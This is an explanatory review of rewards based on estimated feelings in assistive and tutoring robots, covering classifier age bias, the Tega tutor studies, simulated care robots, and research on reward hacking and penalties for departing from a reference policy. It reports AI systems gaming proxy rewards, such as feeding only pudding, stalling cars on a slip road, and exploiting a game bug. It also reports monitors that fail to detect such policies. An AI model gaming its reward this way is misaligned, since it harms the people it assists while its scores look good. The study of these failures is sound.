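Classifiers learn mainly from photographs of younger adults, while many users of assistive robots are old. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five publicly available classifiers on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 people aged 19 to 80, who had posed six expressions. All five were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 and over than on people aged 19 to 31. One of the five was published in 2025 and had outperformed its competitors on standard tests, so recent progress has not removed the problem.

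People also find older faces harder to read, and human raters scored 8.6 points lower on them. But the classifiers made errors on particular expressions that people did not make, and these errors depended on the training photographs. Classifiers trained on the AffectNet collection mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones 62 per cent of the time. Those trained on another collection, RAF-DB, were more accurate on neutral faces but misclassified more than half of the older angry, disgusted and frightened faces that at least 90 per cent of human raters had identified correctly.

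If a robot learns from its user's face, an AffectNet classifier may lead it to treat an older man calmly eating dinner as distressed. Since all five classifiers recognised happy faces almost perfectly at every age, the robot's most reliable way to avoid a penalty would be to keep him smiling. A robot with an RAF-DB classifier, by contrast, could frighten him without being penalised.

Some fairly simple changes can make these networks more accurate for older people. Wang retrained only the last layer of each network on older faces, which reduced the age gap from between 11 and 21 points to about 4 or less. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, gave more weight to under-represented ages during training, and also tried having the network predict age or take it as an input. They report consistent improvements for older people, especially on the expressions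 that networks most often got wrong. However, both studies tested older people using the same collection of posed photographs, and posed expressions may look quite different from spontaneous ones, such as the face of someone who dislikes their food.

There has been little research on this problem. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) reviews work from 2015 to September 2024, and Wang notes that it found only 31 studies, six of which examined how age affected accuracy. None of the tests described here measured accuracy for people with facial weakness after a stroke, or for people with Parkinson's disease, which can make a face almost expressionless. The closest evidence about disabled users comes from Jain and colleagues' study of autistic children, in which differences between the children caused as much difficulty as anything they had in common. Training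 on the individual user is the obvious response, but each child's early sessions were a poor guide to the later ones.

### Missing faces and unanswered surveys

Even a perfect classifier needs a face to classify. Suppose a user is content in 60 video frames, each scoring +40, and unhappy in 40, each scoring −40. The true mean is

(60 × 40 − 40 × 40) / 100 = +8

Now suppose the user tends to turn away when unhappy, so that the camera loses half of the unhappy frames. The mean of the remaining 80 frames is

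(60 × 40 − 20 × 40) / 80 = +20

The average is two and a half times too high even though every visible frame is scored correctly. This error can change which way of helping the robot learns to choose. Suppose a second way leaves the user content in 65 frames and unhappy in 35, with the face visible throughout, so its mean is +12. The user is better off with the second way, but the robot learns to choose the first because its inflated average is higher.

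Counting each missing frame as zero gives +16 for the first way of helping, which is still too high. The 80 visible frames show only that its true mean is between +8 and +24, depending on how the user felt in the other 20. A cautious designer could use +8, but the robot would then be penalized whenever the user turned to talk to her daughter.

Losing frames at random would add noise without raising the average. In Jain and colleagues' recordings, the software had low confidence that it had found the child's face in 38 per cent of frames. These gaps lasted only three frames on average, so the researchers could bridge most of them by taking the median over each second. But the software's confidence in finding a face was one of the seven most useful features for predicting engagement, so the losses were not random. The classifier used the missing face as evidence, which is better than discarding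 the frame.

Some ratings are missing as well. Online recommendation systems have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they can survey users about only a tiny fraction of what they watch or read. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps with an imputation network, a model that predicts the satisfaction rating a user would have given. A second network, trained together with the first, learns what to recommend from a reward that includes the predicted rating. Christakopoulou and colleagues report promising results from a test on a large commercial platform.

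Anna's robot could do something similar. If she rates 20 meals out of 100, a model could learn how her ratings relate to her eating speed and expressions, and then predict ratings for the other 80. Most of the robot's reward would then come from predicted ratings. If she tends not to rate meals on evenings when she is fed up, the model will have few examples of such evenings, and it may predict a high rating because she ate fast, when she just wanted the meal to be over.

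Surveys are worth the trouble because they contain information that behaviour doesn't, and predicting the missing answers from behaviour risks losing that information. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes the related criticism that work in this area still mostly relies on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or training on past data. This makes it hard to keep the sparse survey answers aligned with the plentiful behavioural data as the system keeps learning.

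### Legal limits in Europe

Estimating feelings from faces may also be illegal. Since February 2025, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction as one of these emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its stated concerns include that these systems are unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

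A school in the EU therefore could not use a tutoring robot that estimates how much pupils are enjoying a lesson from their faces or voices and adjusts the lesson to match. The robot could still ask pupils to rate the lesson, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. A rehabilitation clinic may be able to rely on the medical exception. The prohibition does not cover Anna's feeding robot at home, but the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Whoever deploys such a system must also normally tell the people exposed to it that it is operating.

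## Robot tutors and simulated care robots that learn from estimated feelings

A designer who builds a reward from estimates of a user's feelings has to decide what to include and how much weight to give each part. Two studies with Tega, a furry, teddy-bear-sized robot from the MIT Media Lab, give the exact formulas they used.

### Turning valence and engagement into a reward

In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) took Tega into three Boston-area preschool classrooms for two months. Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught the Spanish words, while Tega joined in as a teammate and showed some emotion after each task. Tega's learning algorithm controlled these reactions.

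A phone beside the robot filmed the child's face and ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimates valence from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100. The reward was

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first part converts valence to a scale from 0 to 100, so the reward has the same range.

The robot's state combined four variables: valence (negative, medium or positive), engagement (low or high), whether the child had used the tablet in the past five seconds, and whether the child's last answer was right. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. The robot could take seven actions. Six were reactions that each combined one of three levels of valence with high or low engagement, ranging from excitement to a yawn with the words "I'm tired." The seventh was to do nothing.

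The robot learned by a method called SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action. It kept a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each of the 168 pairs of state and action, estimating how much reward would follow from taking action a in state s. Akalin and Loutfi give the rule for updating an entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is the learning rate. If later rewards are ignored (γ = 0), an entry of 50 followed by a reward of 60 would rise to 55 in the first session, when α was 0.5, and to 51 in the last, when α was 0.1. The robot experimented by acting at random 75 per cent of the time in the first session, 50 per cent in the second and 25 per cent after that. Otherwise it took the action with the highest entry.

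Affdex sent 20 readings a second, but only when it detected a face, so a child who turned away produced no readings. Gordon and colleagues smoothed the patchy data by taking the median of 20 readings.

### What the weights allow

A point of engagement adds 0.6 to the reward, three times as much as a point of valence on Affdex's own scale. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 alone would make it one and a half times as much, but the formula also halves the valence scale, so a point of valence adds 0.2.

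Suppose a child has a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50, which gives a reward of 54. The robot then does something funny, which raises her valence to 50 but lowers her engagement to 42. The reward rises to 55.2, even though the robot now classes her engagement as low instead of high, since the dividing line is 50.

Valence and engagement can move in opposite directions in practice. Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each of the Tega robot's nonverbal behaviours. After a yawn, the children's valence rose and their engagement fell, perhaps because they found it funny. Yawning would have raised the immediate reward whenever valence rose by more than three times as much as engagement fell.

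The robot's reward did not include any measure of the child's Spanish. Its state included whether the child's last answer was right, but the robot received no reward for a right answer unless the child's facial expression also changed. Making the game fun may still help, since a four-year-old who enjoys it may play for longer.

The yawn was the only behaviour that significantly changed engagement. Nodding and leaning in raised valence, and a sad display lowered it sharply. A learning algorithm responds to differences in reward between actions, so if nearly all of the robot's actions leave engagement unchanged, the engagement part of the reward hardly affects which action looks best, however large its weight. The robot may therefore have learned mostly from valence, even though the designers gave more weight to engagement.

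### Happier children, but no test of their Spanish

Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children and analysed the results of 18. They excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Nine of the 18 had a robot that learned from them, and the other nine had one that kept its starting policy.

Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the comparison robot (p = 0.0251). Each average had a standard error of 6, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and most of the contrast comes from the fall in the comparison group. The two groups' valence did not differ significantly in the last session. Gordon and colleagues had also already seen that engagement hardly responded to the robot when they hypothesised that personalisation would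 affect valence and not engagement.

The learning robot may have done better even if it learned little about individual children. The starting policy mirrored the child's mood and leaned towards negative emotion when the child was wrong or had stopped playing, so the comparison robot may simply have seemed too gloomy. The learning robot's random choices could also have made it more varied and less boring.

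After seven sessions of a few minutes each, the policies had not converged. The robot also never detected a sustained negative valence in any child, so it could not learn how to respond to an unhappy one. Perhaps no child was unhappy for long, but the robot may also have missed it because it received data only when it could see a face.

The children learned some Spanish, especially the words the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues report no comparison of the words learned in the two groups. Their main result is a difference in one part of the reward, measured by the same software that supplied the reward. This result does not show whether the robot's learning helped or hindered the children's.

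### Adding learning to the reward

In a later Tega study, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) included children's learning in the reward. They worked for three months with 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or learning English. Once a week, the robot told a child a story from a picture book and asked questions about it, and the child then retold the story.

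The robot learned how difficult the stories should be. It distinguished six kinds of sentence, according to whether they contained words the child was unlikely to know and whether the grammar was below, near or above the child's level. It then used its estimates for these six kinds to choose among 81 books. The reward was

r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score came from the child's face and from whether the child answered the robot's question:

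engagement = 25n if the child answered, or 25(n − 5) if not

The number n runs from 1 to 4 and shows which quarter of the child's usual range of facial arousal the current reading falls into. The learning score came from the retelling:

- −100 if the child used no phrase matching the robot's sentence
- 0 if the matching phrase had familiar words and easy grammar
- 50 if it had either a new word or grammar near or above the child's level
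- 100 if it had both

Park and colleagues included engagement so that the algorithm would not always choose the hardest story, which offered the most learning points. But the formula still lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on the other. Suppose a child answers with great excitement and then repeats nothing from the story. The reward is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Another child listens with a still face, doesn't answer, and later uses a new word in a difficult sentence. The reward is again 0, although the second child has given much better evidence of learning.

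The second child scores low on engagement partly because the formula uses arousal as a proxy for it. Affdex's arousal score reflects facial muscle activity, so a child listening intently with a still face gets a low score. Park and colleagues checked the measure and found that arousal was higher before questions children tried to answer than before those they didn't. The difference was statistically significant but small (effect size 0.095, or 0.240 among children with the personalised robot).

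The children with the personalised robot also had higher skin conductance and leaned forward more often than those whose robot followed a fixed curriculum. Park and colleagues interpret both as signs of greater engagement. However, the children with the personalised robot also leaned back more often, and their skin conductance was already higher during the opening chat, which was the same for both groups.

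The evidence on learning is better because it came from a separate test. For each of 25 words that the researchers had planted in the stories, the child had to pick the right picture out of four. The average error rate was 0.51 with the personalised robot and 0.61 with the fixed curriculum. Children who had no robot, and so never heard the stories, averaged 0.75, the rate expected from guessing. Children with the personalised robot knew about two and a half more words on average than those with the fixed curriculum, a significant difference (p = 0.028).

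The benefit is real, but reading the children's faces may not have contributed to it. The personalised robot fitted the stories to each child's vocabulary and grammar, whereas the other robot moved every child up through the same levels. A robot that used only the children's retellings might have done just as well, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

These policies hadn't converged either. Each child's table had 120 entries, and the robot had tried each one fewer than four times on average. Any two children's policies agreed on the best action only 21 per cent of the time, which Park and colleagues take as strong evidence of personalisation. But with six actions to choose from, two random policies would agree about 17 per cent of the time, so the low agreement could just mean that the robot had too little data.

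### Changing only the reward

The two Tega studies differed in more than their rewards, so comparing them cannot show how changing the reward affected the children. The first rewarded good feelings and got happier children, and the second also rewarded learning and got children who knew more words. The later robot also chose stories instead of emotional reactions, used a different learning algorithm, taught different children and had a different comparison group. The first study did not compare the groups' vocabulary, and the second did not compare their valence. A controlled test would keep the robot and its actions the same, change only the reward, and measure both outcomes.

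In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) came closer to this with a small humanoid robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. At the start of each conversation, the robot chose whether to speak slowly, normally or fast, and whether to be concise or detailed. It learned by Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each setting, draws a random value from each range and uses the setting with the highest draw. A setting that the robot has rarely tried has a wide range, so the robot still sometimes picks it.

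The researchers ran the robot for 480 conversations with each of three rewards. Depending on the reward, a conversation counted as a success if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7, if it ended with thanks or a farewell, or if it contained at least two exchanges. They set the rating threshold at 6 because visitors tend to rate generously, and most conversations would have succeeded with a threshold of 5.

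The robot's way of speaking varied with the reward. When it learned from ratings, it spoke at normal speed in 70 per cent of conversations. When it learned from farewells, it most often used normal-speed, concise speech. When it learned from the number of exchanges, it mostly used slow, concise speech or fast, detailed speech. Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward fundamentally changes what the robot learns.

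Their appendix makes that conclusion less secure. In another 450 conversations, the robot used the six settings about equally often, and the researchers scored the results in all three ways. Fast speech did best on all three measures. Slow, concise speech, which the robot chose most often when it learned from the number of exchanges, did worst on that measure. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech had never led to a farewell when the robot was learning from farewells, but in these conversations they did so 29 and 47 per cent of the time, respectively.

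Song and colleagues did not rely on this comparison because most of the extra conversations took place on holidays, when the mall has different visitors. Their caution is fair, but their reason for it also suggests that the settings the robot favoured depended heavily on who was there. Bad luck probably contributed too, since both of the settings that never led to a farewell failed in all five of their initial trials, and the robot then tried them only seven more times in total.

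Whichever reward is best, none of the three recorded whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

### How common these rewards are

Akalin and Loutfi's 2021 survey shows that the Tega designs were not unusual. Its summary tables have 46 entries, some covering several papers. The reward comes from human feedback in 24 entries, and that feedback is implicit in 15 of them. Ten of those 15 use signs of feeling, comfort, attention or engagement, according to the entries' descriptions.

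One robot used its listeners' laughs and smiles to learn which jokes to tell. A chess companion for children received a reward when a child's estimated mood improved after the robot offered support. Another robot adjusted its distance from people, its gaze and the speed of its movements to reduce signs of discomfort, such as people shifting their bodies.

Designers don't always agree on whether higher arousal is good. The robot Brian 2.0 helped people with a card-matching game while a clip on the ear measured their heart rate. Its software treated high arousal without a matching pair as stress, and the robot acted to reduce it. In the second Tega study, more arousal always meant more reward. The two robots measured arousal differently and played with different people, so both choices may have been sensible, but neither robot could have detected a wrong choice from its reward.

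Akalin and Loutfi also report that the most common way of evaluating these robots is to add up the reward they collect. This total can show that a learning algorithm works, but it can't reveal a bad reward, because a robot that exploits one will also have a high total.

### Newer tutors and the place of learning

More recent work on tutoring software has the same problem. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online practice system whose designers wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged. Neither outcome can be observed directly, so the researchers and subject experts listed measures the system could calculate from students' logs and combined them into one reward.

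A designer can require a minimum amount of learning instead of giving learning a weight in the reward. *MC-CPO* (2026) proposes a software tutor that maximises engagement while keeping three penalties below fixed limits. The penalties are for too little progress towards mastery, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning. A tutor that kept pupils happy with easy encouragement would break these limits, whereas under a weighted sum enough excitement could make up for any lack of learning. The limits apply to expected totals, though, so a poor lesson is still acceptable if enough others are good. The tutor also has to measure mastery, and that measure can be wrong.

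*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) goes further and trains language-model tutors on learning gain alone. On a set of maths dialogues, the largest had the highest win rate against human teachers of all the tutors tested. But this reward gives the tutors no incentive to build rapport or encourage students. The simulated student was also a language model, without the feelings that might lead a child to give up. Gordon and colleagues had designed their tutor for such children, because well-chosen lessons don't help someone who is too discouraged to pay attention.

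So leaving feelings out of the reward also has a drawback. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses personalisation in robots generally, recommends that educational robots promote "productive" engagement, which leads to learning, over engagement that comes from novelty or superficial socialising. This aim seems right, but a camera alone can't distinguish the two. The robot also needs some evidence of what the child has learned, which usually comes later than visible reactions such as smiles.

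### Simulated patients with preset preferences

A robot that washes or feeds people can't safely begin by trying random movements on them, so researchers often train such robots in simulation. The simulated person has no feelings, so the designer has to invent some for the robot to estimate.

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, built a widely used simulator of this kind. Its robot arms scratch an itch, wash an arm in bed, give food or water, pull on a sleeve, and lift an arm back onto a bed. At each step, the robot receives a task reward, for example for getting food into the mouth, plus a "human preference" reward:

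r = r_task − Σ ωᵢCᵢ

Each C is a cost to the person and each ω is its weight. A switch turns off the costs that don't apply to a task.

| Cost to the simulated person | Weight |
|---|---|
| The robot's hand moving fast | 0.25 |
| Force away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near that place | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilling on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1.0 |
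| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights set how much each discomfort counts relative to the others, as they did for Tega. One unit of spilling counts as much as four units of speed or 100 units of misplaced force. The formula assumes that these ratios are the same for everyone, that discomforts simply add up, and that enough progress on the task can make up for any of them. It doesn't penalize the robot for making people feel rushed or for doing something they would rather do themselves.

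Erickson and colleagues first trained robots to help a simulated person who kept still. They then let the person learn to move too, for example by turning an arm so the robot could reach an itch underneath. Average success on five tasks, counting only the robot with the highest reward on each, rose from 53 to 83 per cent.

Helpful movement probably does make assistance easier, but the simulated person and the robot were maximising the same reward. The person could never dislike something the formula scored well, so training could not reveal that the formula had left something out. A real user, for example, might flinch or want to hold the cup.

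The designer's formula did account for one kind of harm. On the arm-lifting task, robots often used the thin edge of their tool, which pressed hard on the person's skin. The preference reward penalised this heavily, and every robot's average score was negative. The reward was right in this case, but the robots failed to learn the task, and even the best one succeeded in only 8 per cent of trials.

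Other researchers have since used these preferences in place of people. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) describes robots that learned from comparisons between behaviours. In the simulated tests, the researchers used the preference formula, with different weights for each type of user, to judge 5,000 comparisons per task and type. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can recover known preferences, but it can't show that anyone has them. *PrefCLM* (2024) reports training a feeding robot with the simulator's default weights before a user study, and calls the simulator's reward functions "ground-truth".

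In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) simulate people with different preferences instead of assuming that everyone wants the same thing. The simulated people prefer different ranges of force and speed, dislike repeated new contacts to different degrees, and care more about some of these than others. The designers set the preference part of the reward at 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum available at each step, so they still decide how much preferences matter overall.

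For each task, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people with varied preferences and disabilities. They trained robots with some of these people and tested the robots with others. The robots did worse with people whose combinations of preferences were new to them, even though the simulator includes those preferences in the robot's observations. The gap narrowed considerably when the people in training and testing were similar. A robot trained this way may therefore suit real users only as far as they resemble the people its designers imagined, and real users can differ in many more ways than force, speed and number of contacts.

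## What optimisation does to an imperfect reward

A reward can track a user's welfare well in ordinary use and still produce a harmful robot, because the highest scores often come from unusual behaviour, where nobody has checked whether the reward is right.

Suppose Anna's robot can serve a meal in four ways. It begins by copying her carers, who use three of them equally often and the fourth, serving only pudding, about once a month. The table gives made-up scores out of 10 for each option.

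| Way of serving a meal | Share of meals | Estimated pleasure | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Anna's own pace | 33% | 6 | 6 |
| Slightly too fast | 33% | 5 | 5 |
| Rushed | 33% | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing but pudding | 1% | 9 | 1 |

When meals follow the carers' habits, Anna's average welfare is 0.33 × (6 + 5 + 3) + 0.01 × 1 = 4.63. Estimated pleasure has a correlation of about 0.81 with welfare, so it looks like a good proxy. The robot then learns to maximise estimated pleasure and serves pudding at every meal. The average estimate rises from 4.71 to 9, and Anna's welfare falls to 1.

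For the three common ways of serving a meal, the estimate equals welfare exactly. It is wrong only for pudding meals, which make up 1 per cent of the total. If a designer asked a doctor to assess 20 random meals, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none was a pudding meal, and the designer would then find a perfect correlation between the estimate and welfare. The correlation would hold for the meals Anna's carers usually serve, but the robot is about to serve different ones.

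### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

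A proxy reward is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Switching from the carers' habits to always serving pudding does this. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, and a robot limited to that set can't raise its proxy return by switching to a policy with a lower true return.

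Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

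If the proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen. So a designer can sometimes leave something that matters out of the proxy without causing harm.

Ignoring differences in importance is also sometimes safe. Suppose the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room, so the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen. The designer has to know roughly how much the kitchen matters to tell whether ignoring the difference is safe.

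These examples assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. The main theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* sets a much stricter condition for robots that can also act at random. If all such policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

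Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a policy of cleaning only the kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A policy of tossing a coin each day and cleaning only the attic if it lands heads earns an average of 0.5 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner. With fixed plans, the robot could only swap one whole room for another, but randomness lets it give up one room for a chance of cleaning another.

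The general proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A robot that can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction can make that change. The theorem therefore still applies if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

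If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but the designer's proxy may not be unhackable. Removing the pudding meals from the robot's list would solve Anna's problem, but the designer would first have to know that pudding was causing it.

The theorem has less bearing on real robots than it might seem to, because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no learning algorithm would ever find them. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which an obscure policy has a low proxy return but a high true one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to happen upon a policy that solves climate change. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from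 certain to lead to hacking.

The theorem does rule out a general guarantee. A designer can't show that an estimate of satisfaction is safe to maximise just by noting that it is simpler than welfare or agrees with it in most cases. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

### Stronger learners and sudden failures

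Whether a robot finds the flaw in its reward depends partly on how well it searches. Suppose one in every hundred possible behaviours has a badly inflated score, like the pudding meals. A robot that tries ten behaviours at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one with an inflated score, and the chance rises to 95 per cent if it tries 300.

Pan and colleagues tested this idea in four simulated environments: road traffic, the management of a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies, covering the three kinds of reward error described earlier. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the resulting behaviour with a formula they had designated as the true reward. The study involved no robots, but the simulators let them calculate both rewards exactly.

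Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

In one case, a neural network controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting, even though the people on the slip road were stuck.

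In the COVID-19 simulation, the proxy included health and economic costs but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were many visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues point out that people may not accept restrictions when they see no reason for them.

Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. When the traffic network could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More COVID-19 testing gave the network better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In the Atari game, longer training with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. That proxy was not among the five that failed as the networks grew,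 so a proxy that passes one test of this kind may still fail another.

Stronger learners did not always do worse on the true reward. A different Atari proxy rewarded the player for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some networks exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

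If the same pattern holds for assistive robots, a reward that seemed safe in a trial may fail after an upgrade. Neither of the two Tega tutors had settled on a policy by the end of its study, so they were very unlikely to have found an obscure way to inflate the reward. The studies are therefore little evidence of what the same rewards would produce after a year of daily use, or in a robot that pooled data from thousands of children.

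An engineer may not notice the change in time. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their choice of actions differed from a trusted policy's. They scored the detectors with AUROC, the measure Jain and colleagues used for their engagement classifiers, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The best detector for the COVID-19 task scored 88 per cent there but only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

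### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Anna's robot caused harm by constantly doing something that her carers did once a month. One remedy is to let the robot maximise the proxy but penalise it for moving too far from a reference policy, a trusted way of behaving such as imitating her carers.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build both a definition and a method on this idea. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

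J(π, true) < J(π_ref, true)

In Anna's case, estimated pleasure meets the requirement, with r = 0.81, and the pudding policy counts as hacking because its welfare of 1 is below the carers' 4.63. A reward unrelated to her welfare would not count as a proxy. If the robot learned a policy with a welfare of 4.7, it would not be hacking its reward, because that is still above the carers' level, even though a welfare of 6 was possible.

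To measure how far a new policy has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies. They use the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / old share

Because χ² divides by the old share, the penalty is large when a policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does. Serving pudding at every meal has a χ² of 99, compared with 2.03 for always feeding Anna at her own pace.

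They then prove a lower limit on how the true reward can change:

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Under the formula, a gain in the proxy guarantees a gain in the true reward only if it is large enough to outweigh the change in behaviour. Serving pudding constantly raises estimated pleasure by 3.27 standard deviations, but the term for the change in behaviour is 5.78, so a gain in welfare is not guaranteed. Welfare could fall by as much as 4.0 points under the formula, and it actually falls by 3.63.

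Since nobody can maximise the true reward directly, the robot maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty:

penalised score = average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²)

In Anna's case, λ is about 0.764. The table shows the results for the carers' habits, two extreme policies, and the mix of meals with the highest penalised score.

| Policy | Average estimated pleasure | χ² | Penalised score | Welfare |
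|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers' habits | 4.71 | 0 | 4.71 | 4.63 |
| Always at Anna's own pace | 6.00 | 2.03 | 4.91 | 6.00 |
| Always pudding | 9.00 | 99 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Best mix by penalised score | 5.92 | 0.97 | 5.17 | 5.45 |

Under the best mix, the robot feeds Anna at her own pace at 68 per cent of meals, slightly too fast at 26 per cent, and only pudding at 6 per cent. It no longer rushes her. She still gets six times as many pudding meals as her carers gave her, but she is better off overall. The penalty also keeps the robot from adopting the best policy available, which is to feed her at her own pace every time.

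This calculation uses the true correlation, which no designer knows, because computing it requires the true reward. The designer who found a perfect correlation in 20 meals would conclude that r = 1. λ would then be zero, so the penalty would disappear and the robot would go back to serving pudding.

The usual way of training chatbots from human feedback also penalises departures from a reference policy, but it compares the actions each policy would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss harm that builds up. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A feeding robot that offered one spoonful fewer than usual at each meal could cause a similar problem. Comparing situations as well as actions would reveal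 the problem, provided the robot's description of the situation included Anna's weight.

Chatbot training also usually measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than χ². The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour has become. For constant pudding, it is ln 100, or about 4.6, while χ² is 99. A larger λ can make up for some of this difference, but χ² still penalises very rare behaviour more heavily relative to moderate changes.

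### How well the penalty works

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on versions of the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations, a small grid on which a simulated robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. On the grid, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. For the language model, the true reward was the score from a large model of people's preferences, and the proxy was the score from a smaller one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, so higher or less negative numbers are better.

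| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

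Every learned policy did worse than its reference policy without a penalty, often much worse, and better than it with the χ² penalty. The language model gives one response at a time, so penalising situations and actions is equivalent to penalising actions alone, and the small difference comes only from the choice of divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for each method, and the table shows the result with the highest true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Somewhat reassuringly, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the χ² penalty and the comparison of situations tended to work across a wider range of strengths than the usual method.

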